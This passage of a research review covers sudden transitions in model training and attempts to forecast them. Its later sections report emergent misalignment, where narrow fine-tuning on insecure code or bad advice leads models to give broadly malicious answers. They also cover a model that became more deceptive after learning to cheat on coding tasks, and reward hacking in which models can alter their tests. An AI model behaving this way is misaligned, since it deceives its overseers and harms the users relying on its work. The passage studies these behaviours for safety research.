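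Anderson calls the change for law a phase transition, but comparing two model sizes cannot show whether a change is sudden. The models also come from different Llama releases, so size may not be the only cause. The count is 501 for mathematics at both sizes and for law at the smaller one, which could mean that the calculation stopped at a ceiling of about 500 directions. If so, the true count for mathematics might have changed without anyone noticing.

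Comparisons of more models have mostly found gradual change. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that the number of directions in which nearby activations vary falls systematically as models and their training sets grow. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found that representations of emotions became continuously more distinct with model size across twelve models. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that the arrangement of emotions in the Gemma 2 family largely kept its shape as the models grew.

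Even a sharp difference between models of different sizes would not show that a model's representations reorganised during training. The 70-billion-parameter Llama may have represented legal questions compactly from early in its training.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

If a score stays at chance in every existing model, extrapolating it gives no clue to when it will rise. Snell and colleagues found a way round this. When they fine-tuned models on a task, the models began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, meaning at an earlier stage or smaller size, and more fine-tuning data moved this point further. They described the shift with what they call an emergence law,

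E(D) = k (ln D)^α + C,

where E is the pretraining loss at which models begin to beat chance after fine-tuning on D examples, and k, α and C are fitted to the results. Reducing D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

They fitted the law to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and predicted when models with 7 and 13 billion would begin to beat chance. On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to test how early they could predict this. On MMLU and the math word problems, the prediction worked with about a quarter of the training compute at which the ability first appeared. On common sense and judging whether sentences are grammatical, it required about half.

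The larger models already existed, and Snell and colleagues compared different formulas on the same four tasks, so these predictions were not true forecasts. Their one true forecast was that Llama 2 models would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check it, because the series stopped at 70 billion. The method also assumes that each task has a fixed threshold, but Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the threshold may vary from one run to the next. Snell and colleagues also do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up an internal change or brings out an ability that the model already has. The law predicts the abilities of larger models rather than changes later in the same training run.

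### Checking a claimed jump

A claim that a model acquired an ability suddenly during training is more convincing if it passes four checks:

- **Continuous metric.** The rise should remain when researchers score the probability of the correct answer, and they should compare that score with what pure guessing would give.
- **Dense checkpoints.** Several checkpoints should fall within the rise, which was not the case in Olsson and colleagues' large models.
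- **Several seeds.** Researchers should plot each run separately, because runs that jump at different times have a smooth average.
- **Internal measure.** Something inside the model should change abruptly too, and researchers should choose what to measure before they know when the score rose.

Syntactic attention in BERT does fairly well on these checks, except that the grammar score is not a continuous metric. Passing all four checks would still not establish a phase transition in the physicist's sense, which also requires the change to sharpen as the system grows. For the largest models, the check on seeds usually takes too much compute, because it requires repeating the whole pretraining run.

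## Attempts to forecast a transition before it happens

After a training run ends, researchers can find many things that changed before a jump in ability. Some would have been useful warnings, but others change early in every run, whether or not the ability appears. To turn a precursor into a forecast, researchers must decide in advance what counts as an alarm, apply that rule to runs whose outcome is still unknown, and count the false alarms.

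*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) defines four terms for scoring such forecasts. The event is the first time a run crosses a fixed behavioural threshold. The lead time is the amount of training between the alarm and the event. A negative run is one in which the event does not happen during training, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative runs that set off the alarm. Some negative runs would reach the event with more training, while others have settled into a wrong solution. Researchers can also create negative runs by removing something the ability needs, such as the relevant training data.

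A long lead time means little unless the false-alarm rate is also known. An alarm that goes off at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead time and never misses a transition, but it is useless. A high correlation between alarm times and transition times doesn't show that a method gives advance warning either, because a method that only detects transitions as they happen would also produce a high correlation.

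### Critical slowing down

Physicists and ecologists have a general warning sign, called critical slowing down, that does not require knowing the mechanism behind a transition. As the transition approaches, the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the second-order polynomial ½rm² + ¼m⁴, a small displacement from m = 0 shrinks as e^(−rt), so the recovery time is proportional to 1/r and grows as r falls towards the transition at 0. Random disturbances then accumulate, because earlier ones have not faded when the next arrive. The variance of m grows as 1/r, and the correlation between values of m one time unit apart is e^(−r). As r falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

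A first-order jump can happen without critical slowing down, because the valley the system occupies is still steep when the competing solution becomes the better one. The slowing appears only if the system stays in that valley until the valley is about to vanish. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) adds that theory also predicts no slowing down before transitions caused by sudden shocks or rapid changes in conditions.

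The warning signal can also be present but hidden. In *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) analysed a system in which only one of many dimensions is losing stability and an observer measures a mixture of that dimension and stable ones. In their model, the variance along the unstable dimension grows as 1/√d, where d is the control parameter's distance from the tipping point. An observer who measured only that dimension would see the variance rise by 50 per cent with 44 per cent of the distance still to go. If the stable dimensions contribute ten times as much variance as the unstable one at the start, the total rises by 50 per cent only when 2.4 per cent of the distance is left.

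A network has far more directions than this model, so a coarse summary such as the overall loss could hide the signal completely. The theory also assumes that the system settles much faster than the control parameter changes, but a network in the middle of training generally has not settled.

A signal may be a poor predictor even if theory predicts it and instruments can detect it. Proverbio and colleagues studied honeybee colonies, which can collapse abruptly. Their mathematical models show critical slowing down as the death rate of foraging bees rises. In simulations, though, detecting it reliably required longer records, with more frequent measurements, than beekeepers usually have. In temperature data from real hives, trends resembling critical slowing down barely distinguished colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature distinguished them slightly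 better. Studies of neural networks likewise need to compare training runs that undergo a transition with runs that don't, and to compare the proposed signal with a simpler measure.

### Warnings of grokking

Grokking is a convenient test case for early warnings because the jump is large and the networks take little computation to train. An early attempt, *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), looked for slow oscillations in the learning curve during the first few passes through the data. Networks with these oscillations tended to grok if training went on for long enough. The oscillations predicted whether a network would grok, which helped avoid wasting computation on hopeless settings, but they did not predict when it would happen.

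Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses the commutator defect, a measure of how the loss curves, as a warning signal. Xu trains the network for one step on batch A and then one on batch B, returns to the starting point, and takes the two steps in the opposite order. The endpoints can differ only if the loss surface curves, because the first step then changes the slope at which the second begins. The defect is the distance between the endpoints divided by the product of the two step lengths. Xu's criterion for a warning is that the defect exceeds both a fixed floor and ten times its starting value.

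Xu trained transformers on two tasks. In SCAN, the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the bracket task, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested, after training on only 50 sequences. The defect rose before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in all 15 such bracket runs. In the remaining SCAN run, the alarm never went off. Lead times ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps.

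These leads are impressive, but the alarm is a poor guide to timing. Xu fits a power law in which the lead grows slightly faster than the time to grok, and concludes that the warning improves when training is slow. To use the formula, one would have to know already when the network will grok. An exponent slightly above 1 is also close to automatic if the alarm goes off early in every run, since the lead is then nearly the whole wait. On the bracket task, three runs with the same learning rate set off the alarm at step 200 and grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. At a lower learning rate, the order was reversed:

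| Alarm (step) | Grokking (step) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44,000 |
| 9,000 | 32,000 |
| 13,500 | 29,000 |

The false-positive rate is also unclear. Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, because none of them grokked. But a false positive occurs when the defect crosses the threshold in a run that never groks, so the absence of grokking doesn't rule one out. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that did not grok, well above the tenfold criterion, though perhaps not above the floor.

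Xu's interventions suggest that the defect is related to the cause of grokking. One push along the direction in which the two routes differ roughly halved the time to grok on the bracket task, but prevented grokking on SCAN. Suppressing the parts of the gradient outside the main directions of learning delayed or prevented grokking on both tasks. Even if the defect is part of the cause, it may still be a poor predictor of when grokking will occur.

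In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) measured the representation itself, dividing the average squared distance between the centres of different answer classes by the average squared spread within a class. Golwala computed this ratio on held-out examples and set an alarm for when it reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on modular multiplication, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before grokking, which happened between steps 4,200 and 5,900. A signal based on the size of the weights came after grokking in all eight runs. A third signal, based on slowly changing gradients, came about 2,000 steps before grokking in three runs and thousands of steps after it in four.

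Golwala's lead times are much more consistent than Xu's. However, Golwala dates grokking from when test accuracy passes 95 per cent, so part of the lead time may come after accuracy has started to rise. The ranking of the signals also depends on the task. In one run on permutations, the size of the weights gave 12,600 steps of warning, nearly as much as the new measure's 14,800. All eight runs in the main comparison grokked, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

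### RankMe and the early collapse

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) looked for precursors of many abilities at once. Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million weights, on eight tasks such as sorting, addition and multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty. An ability counted as acquired when the network's accuracy reached 50 per cent and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row.

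The main measure, RankMe, is another count of the directions in use. It has the same formula as Li and colleagues' effective rank, but uses each direction's share of the total spread (the singular values) instead of its share of the variance, so weak directions get more weight. For two directions with spreads in the ratio 3 to 1, RankMe is 1.75 and the variance version is 1.38. Billa computed RankMe separately for each task. It fell sharply within the first 1,000 steps, then recovered, and accuracy on the harder tasks rose later.

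Billa calls a measure a precursor if its characteristic change comes before the ability. For RankMe that change is the low point of the collapse. On the three hard tasks, RankMe was a precursor at every size and with every random seed, in 54 cases out of 54. In the smallest network Billa compared it with four other measures:

| Measure | Hard cases in which it came first | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
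| RankMe | 8 of 8 | None noted |
| Steepest curvature of the loss | 8 of 8 | Swings widely between checkpoints |
| Variety of gradients across batches | 8 of 8 | Noisy |
| Variety of gradients across examples | 3 of 8 | Usually changes too late |
| Local learning coefficient | None | No distinct change to date |

RankMe's perfect score is much less informative than it looks, because the collapse came in the same early window for every task and network size, and the hard tasks are the ones networks learned late. Anything that always happens in the first 1,000 steps will precede an ability that arrives at step 5,000. On easy tasks, where the ability could have come first, Billa often found no gap between the two.

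Billa concludes that RankMe indicates whether a capability will appear, but not the order in which capabilities will appear. The claim about order is well supported, because among the hard tasks the depth of the collapse predicted the order of acquisition no better than chance. Testing whether RankMe can predict that a capability will appear requires runs in which the network failed to learn the task, and there were almost none. The networks learned the task in 142 of the 144 combinations of task, level and size. Billa stopped one of the remaining two runs early, and in the other the smallest network never learned to multiply two-digit numbers. Since the collapse occurred everywhere, it presumably occurred in that run too, and would have been a false alarm.

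The test on a larger language model has the same weakness, because the same early signal preceded both a success and a failure. Pythia-2.8B's accuracy on a logical deduction task rose slowly, from 0 per cent at step 10,000 to 24 per cent at step 50,000 and 50 per cent at step 143,000. RankMe on these prompts had collapsed by step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, which Billa counts as a lead of about 49,000 steps. But RankMe also collapsed at step 32 in Pythia-410M, where accuracy peaked at 28 per cent and then dropped to 4 per cent.

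The study's result with linear probes is more promising. Billa trained these simple classifiers to predict the next correct token from the networks' activations. Just before the 85-million-weight network acquired two-digit addition, a probe identified the correct token 84 per cent of the time, while the network got 48 per cent of whole answers right. This comparison overstates the probe's advantage, because single tokens are easier to get right than whole answers and a probe can learn part of the task itself. Still, a probe measures information relevant to the particular task, unlike a count of directions.

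### Thirty transformers and one precursor

Howe's study of induction heads comes closest to a true forecast. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on an artificial language. In this language, the next token depends on the current one and passages repeat at varying distances, so copying from earlier text improves prediction. The event to be forecast was the point at which a model's advantage on repeated random sequences reached 2 units of loss, which typically makes the correct token about seven times as probable. The models reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

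The alarm relied on the previous-token head, which an ordinary induction head cannot work without. It went off when a score for how strongly a first-layer head attends to the preceding token reached 0.10. The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the training up to the event, and the shortest was 825. The alarms came in nearly the same order as the events, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match.

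A rule based on the training loss had exactly the same correlation. Howe chose its threshold after the fact to give it the best chance, but its median lead was 50 steps, and in the worst case it triggered 25 steps after the jump. The loss curve was therefore good for dating the jump but gave almost no useful warning. The slight early rise in copying ability didn't help either, because its timing was unrelated to that of the jump.

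Howe also compared the precursor with forecasts from the training settings. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied batch size, context length and the amount of repeated text, and found that all three affect when induction heads form. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, none formed. A forecast from the settings is available before training starts, but it is the same for all 30 of Howe's runs. A single guess of step 6,525 would have been within 875 steps of every event. The precursor gives a narrower forecast. Howe measured the errors of the precursor's forecasts on half of the runs and used them to set an interval meant to cover 90 per cent of cases. The interval was typically 300 steps wide, while the events themselves were spread over 1,750 steps. It contained the event in all 15 of the other runs.

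As negative controls, Howe trained ten models on the same language without repeated passages and five models with only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then froze the rule, which was to forecast the event 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on new configurations. A later test used a different rule, described below.

| Test | What was new | Events inside the interval | False alarms |
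|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | Random seeds | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Third blind test | A new learning rate, with a proportional rule | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The results on timing are strong because Howe set the rule before these models existed and said in advance that the fixed interval was the part most likely to fail. The evidence on false alarms is weaker than the word "certified" in the paper's title suggests. Even a rule that misfired half the time would produce no false alarms in three negative runs one time in eight.

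### The trap language

Howe had expected the precursor to form even in the models trained without repeated text, and so to cause false alarms. It did not, because the preceding token in that language is useful only when passages repeat. The negative runs were therefore too easy a test, so Howe built a language in which the next token depends partly on the preceding one. In this new language, a previous-token head improves ordinary prediction even where induction is impossible.

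In this trap language, the simple alarm went off falsely in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. The early rise in copying ability, used alone, also gave a false alarm in 2 of 10 runs. Howe had specified beforehand a combined rule that requires both signals at the same evaluation. This rule raised no false alarms in 10 blocked runs. In the ten runs where induction did appear, the alarm always came first, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

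A circuit's parts can have other uses, so the presence of one part shows only that it is useful for something. In ordinary English text the preceding token is nearly always useful, which makes English much more like the trap language than the simple one. Developers should therefore expect the simple alarm to give false positives on real language models.

Across all 33 manufactured negative runs, the rule suited to each language raised no false alarms. If the runs are comparable, the underlying false-alarm rate is unlikely to be above about 9 per cent. But Howe knew which language needed the combined rule. Someone monitoring a new kind of data would have to use the combined rule from the start or risk choosing the wrong rule.

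### From a fixed delay to a proportion

Howe next tested why the delay of about 975 steps had held in the blind tests. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The delay was not constant whether measured in steps or in tokens.

Measuring the alarm's timing as a proportion of the time from the start of training to the event worked better. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3 per cent of that time, and between 74 and 90 per cent in every run. Howe noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so the third blind test checked it with a new learning rate. The rule now placed the event at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and all five events fell within that range.

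This test was easier to pass than the first two because the interval is wide, spanning practically every ratio in the earlier 80 runs. After an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, which covers most of the range of the original 30 events. The proportional rule is now more robust, but it has lost nearly all the precision that made the precursor better than a single guess. A developer could narrow the interval again by calibrating on runs with the same settings. Nobody has explained the figure of 84 per cent, and Howe leaves open whether it holds for other architectures and abilities. The rule also measures from the start of training, which suits induction heads but may not suit an ability that depends on data introduced halfway through.

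### Robust alarms and quiet alarms

Howe had developed these methods on 466 grokking runs, where several promising alarms failed. In some of these runs, interventions such as holding the size of the weights fixed changed the time to grok by up to a factor of 100. On ordinary runs with handwritten digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60 per cent of the delay, and raised no false alarms on runs that had settled into a wrong solution.

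Howe applied forecasters trained on ordinary runs to the runs with interventions, which changed the training recipe. The size of the weights gave no warning on these runs. The combined forecaster also failed, because it had kept its false alarms low by using the size of the weights as context, and the interventions broke the link between that size and grokking. A probe of the representation alone still gave up to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms where negative runs looked like successful ones.

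One design, Howe's, avoided most of this tradeoff by combining the probe with a range of weight sizes in which earlier experiments had shown that grokking is possible, instead of fitting that range to the new data. The design still predicted the transition a median of 12,400 steps ahead under the same interventions. It works only where someone already understands the mechanism well enough to specify the range.

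On arithmetic tasks, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5 per cent, because some blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before grokking. Thresholds did not transfer between arithmetic and digits in either direction. Another probe, which needed no labels, looked like the best result in the study after validation, where it had a lead of 34,200 steps, but it gave false alarms on new negative runs in a second round of testing. It had mostly been detecting which runs had received an intervention.

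### Public language models

Howe tested whether the order of events holds outside artificial languages by examining checkpoints from five Pythia training runs and two generations of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Model | Tokens seen | Previous-token score | Copying advantage | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.02 | 9.7 at the next checkpoint |
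| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | Above 2 by 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | Above 2 by 21 billion |

The previous-token head appeared first in all three families. The later circuit needs this head, so the order was expected and is a weak test of the forecasting method. The useful finding is that the gap was long enough for public checkpoints to capture the intermediate state. Its length is uncertain, especially in OLMo-2, where the ability could have appeared anywhere in a stretch of 20 billion tokens.

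These models cannot show whether the precursor predicts differences between runs. All five Pythia runs shared the same batch size and context length, and all acquired induction at about 2.1 billion tokens. The models also include no runs in which induction failed to appear. Howe's prediction for Pythia was wrong in two ways. The precursor led by more than expected, and a well-chosen loss threshold did better than expected, though it still came later than the precursor in four of the five runs. The smallest Pythia model later lost much of its induction score, so a correct forecast that an ability will appear does not mean that the final model will have it.

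### Has anyone forecast a transition?

Discussing the local learning coefficient, Barez and colleagues write in their survey that predicting a transition before it occurs "has not yet been demonstrated". This fits the evidence for that measure. They also describe nearly all the evidence that internal changes lead to behavioural ones as retrospective, and forecasting of safety-relevant capabilities as underdeveloped.

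Howe's blind tests are an exception if the statement covers every measure. They applied a fixed rule to new runs, and 19 of 20 forecasts were correct before the change to a proportional rule. The tests do not conflict with the broader judgement, because copying repeated text in a two-layer transformer is very different from a dangerous capability in a large one. Warnings of misaligned behaviour have been less successful so far. The monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) had a median lead of 0 steps.

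Experiments on small models show that a network's internals can be used to predict a sudden ability when the loss shows almost no sign of it. They also show that a warning signal can look excellent until someone tests it on runs where the ability cannot appear. These findings about method should carry over to larger models even if the particular numbers do not.

These forecasting attempts do not show whether most abilities have a precursor that can be measured. Induction heads are an unusually favourable case because researchers already knew the circuit, and one of its parts forms early and produces a recognisable attention pattern. Fact recall might be a good next case, since attention to people's names grows throughout the plateau. Researchers have no agreed circuit to monitor for an ability such as planning a deception, and Howe's method can score a proposed precursor but cannot find one.

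The other obstacle is the need for negative runs, in which a capability cannot form. Howe suggests that developers build a library of such models, including some in which the precursor is useful for another purpose. This takes little compute at small scale, and Howe did all the work on one consumer graphics card. A developer of a very large model usually has a single run and no blocked version of it. Smaller runs could supply the calibration, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that most abilities appear at similar stages across random seeds, though a few runs differ substantially. But the large run will probably have a different batch size and learning rate, and changing those settings changed the delay Howe measured more than twofold.

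## Sudden behavioural change in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Transitions in pretraining mostly change what a model can do. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can also change how a capable model behaves, sometimes within a few dozen training steps. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no comments pointing out the flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the apparent intention behind the code matters as well as its content. The size of the effect also depends on the questions asked.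 Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions selected by Betley's team, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

### When misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences to complete, including one about what it would do to someone who had betrayed it, and another model rated the completions from 0 to 10. Because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment slightly, they also trained a copy of each model on secure code, and counted a model as misaligned only if it scored significantly worse than that copy.

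GPT-4o became misaligned again, but among the open models only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so with both random seeds. Three others did so with one seed out of two. For the seven open-model runs that became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein went back through the checkpoints, about eight per run, to find the last one without significant misalignment:

| Run | Last safe step (of 40) | Share of the coding task learned by then |
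|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |

On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the task of writing insecure code before misalignment appeared. In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model's alignment score was about the same as its twin's until step 8, then fell sharply and ended about 3 points lower than the twin's.

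In all the runs, the model learned most of the task before misalignment emerged. Schreiber and Goldstein describe misalignment as emerging late in training, but in at least one run it emerged at step 8 of 40. The onset times are also less precise than they look, because a checkpoint counts as safe if its difference from the twin is not statistically significant. Misalignment may already have been growing at checkpoints counted as safe.

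Stopping at the last safe checkpoint avoided measurable misalignment in all seven runs. In five of them the model kept at least 90 per cent of its task performance, and in the other two it kept 75 and 87 per cent. OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give customers intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3 per cent of the default instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance.

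Early stopping may not remove all of the bad behaviour, though. Under prompts designed to bring it out, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its twin, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version. Part of the change in Qwen had apparently happened before the ordinary test could detect it.

The delay also depends on what the model is learning. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6 per cent of the task. No stopping point avoided misalignment while keeping 90 per cent of the task. Reckless medical advice is close to the test's questions about safety and harm, so the test may have partly measured the narrow behaviour itself.

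### A sharp drop or steady growth

Misalignment grew more gradually in other experiments. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights on several narrow datasets. In most cases misalignment grew logarithmically as the training loss fell, so each halving of the loss added roughly the same amount. This relationship has no threshold, and it might explain some of the delay that Schreiber and Goldstein saw, because a model's loss can keep falling after its score on a task is close to the maximum. But all of these models were much smaller than DeepSeek-V3.1.

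The conference paper *Emergent Misalignment* reports tests of a 7-billion-parameter model at every checkpoint. During fine-tuning on flawed medical data, the model began to make up facts 18 to 22 checkpoints before it began to give malicious answers. During fine-tuning on flawed mathematics, it also made up more facts but never gave malicious answers, so treating made-up facts as a warning of malicious answers would have produced a false alarm.

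Like exact-match accuracy, the usual scoring method can make a gradual change look abrupt. Many of these studies count an answer as misaligned only if a judge model gives it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. If the typical alignment score falls steadily from 60 to 20, the count of misaligned answers will stay near zero at first and then rise sharply.

A sudden change inside the model would be better evidence of a transition, and Edward Turner and colleagues reported one in 2025. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In its smallest form, the addition to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, whose directions researchers can track during training.

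In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same transition in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained on risky financial advice. At each step they calculated the cosine of the angle between two directions from the vector's current position, one to its position five steps earlier and the other to its position five steps later. The cosine is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angled turn and +1 if it doubles back. It spiked at around step 200, but this did not match the rise in misaligned answers. Rao and colleagues then trained the model on good advice and on bad advice again. The cosine went up and down throughout, whether the model was getting better or worse.

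This makes it doubtful that the turn is a reliable sign of misalignment. It does not rule out a sudden change elsewhere, because the measure covers only the add-on's weights and the experiments used a single model.

Rao and colleagues also found that the recovery can be misleading. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the model, and further bad advice no longer affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the researchers evened out the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again.

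### Persona features in GPT-4o

If training on a few thousand examples of bad code changes a model's answers on unrelated subjects, it presumably affects something the model uses across all those subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for this shared element inside GPT-4o.

The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder. Like a crosscoder, it rebuilds activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations for some of the model's pretraining text and obtained 2.1 million features. Then they ran a set of test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. For each of the top 1,000, they added the feature's direction to the original model's activations and checked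 how often this produced misaligned answers. They kept the ten features with the most control over misalignment.

The strongest of the ten features is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers call it the toxic persona feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. These interventions are good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour, because an increase in its activity alone could have been a side effect.

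Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. A character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so strengthening that character reduces the loss. But the character also has other behaviours, which appear in answers to unrelated questions.

In some cases the toxic persona feature was more active even though the model's sampled answers looked fine. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the mix of good and bad ones. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was bad, or 75 per cent of the code. The feature was already substantially more active at 5 per cent. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, although other tests showed that it had become more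 deceptive.

The mixture experiment varied the amount of bad data, not training time, so it cannot show that the feature would respond before the test during a single training run. The feature's response at 5 per cent bad data could also be either a success or a false alarm, because the models trained on that little bad data never became misaligned on the test.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for incorrect answers. A reward is one number per answer, so it carries far less information than a written example. If that is enough to make a model broadly misaligned, the model probably already had a suitable representation.

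### Recruitment and reorganisation

Strengthening an existing representation is a different internal change from building a new one. Suppose a direction d stands for a reckless speaker, and h is the model's activations for some question. If training strengthens this representation, d stays the same but h moves further along it, so the projection h·d increases. If training instead reorganises the representation, the directions themselves change, as when the arrows in Chen and colleagues' toy network rearrange from a pentagon into a hexagon.

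Researchers can tell the two apart by extracting d separately before and after training. If the two versions have a cosine similarity close to 1 and the projection is larger after training, that suggests recruitment. Either kind of change could be sudden or gradual.

Nadaf tested whether the persona representation exists before fine-tuning, in the same 14-billion-weight Qwen model that Rao and colleagues used. The model read each answer twice, once after an introduction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was the same both times, the difference in activations reflects who the model was told is speaking. Nadaf did this in four domains, including code and medicine, and in each kept the four directions that captured most of the difference. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 51 per cent on average. Random four-dimensional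 subspaces of the 5,120-dimensional activation space would overlap by 4/5,120, or less than 0.1 per cent.

Ordinary fine-tuning made 27.7 per cent of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size instead gave a rate of 27.5 per cent. Adding the subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of answers misaligned.

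These effects are large and the controls are sensible, but removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning data taught, so it may have removed the model's ability to represent bad characters of any kind. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third, so other parts of the model may also contribute to it.

Nadaf's evidence on timing is weaker. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational framing. The difference was only about 7 per cent of the push shared by both, and a step on harmless chat data pushed harder than either. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave no more misaligned answers than those trained with the educational framing.

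In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they mostly found stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the personas come from pretraining, though a link between a feature and a document does not prove that the document created the feature.

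Whether fine-tuning moves a model towards the misalignment persona depends on the training method. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on the same insecure code in two ways. After LoRA, 3.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. The LoRA model's activations moved towards the persona direction, while the fully fine-tuned model's moved away from it. With a second way of measuring the direction, both models' activations moved away, but the fully fine-tuned model's moved further.

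Drake and Eberstadt explain this by treating the persona as a shortcut. A small add-on can reduce the loss most easily by strengthening a character who would write bad code, whereas full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn the bad code directly. However, full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice did produce misalignment, in about 19 per cent of answers. Pushing the model away from the persona direction during that training raised the figure to about 28 per cent.

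*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) similarly reports that removing a misalignment direction found in one model could have the opposite effect on a model trained on different data. So probably no single persona direction accounts for every case.

The evidence for recruitment does not rule out some reorganisation as well. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes testing this by tracking the model's representations and answers together throughout fine-tuning and comparing them with those of models trained on harmless data.

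### Tipping into reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high reward without doing the task, by exploiting a flaw in how its answers are scored. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied how this develops in two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, as they learned to solve programming problems. The models earned most of their reward by passing tests. Wu and Tang gave them the ability to alter the tests but never prompted them to use it.

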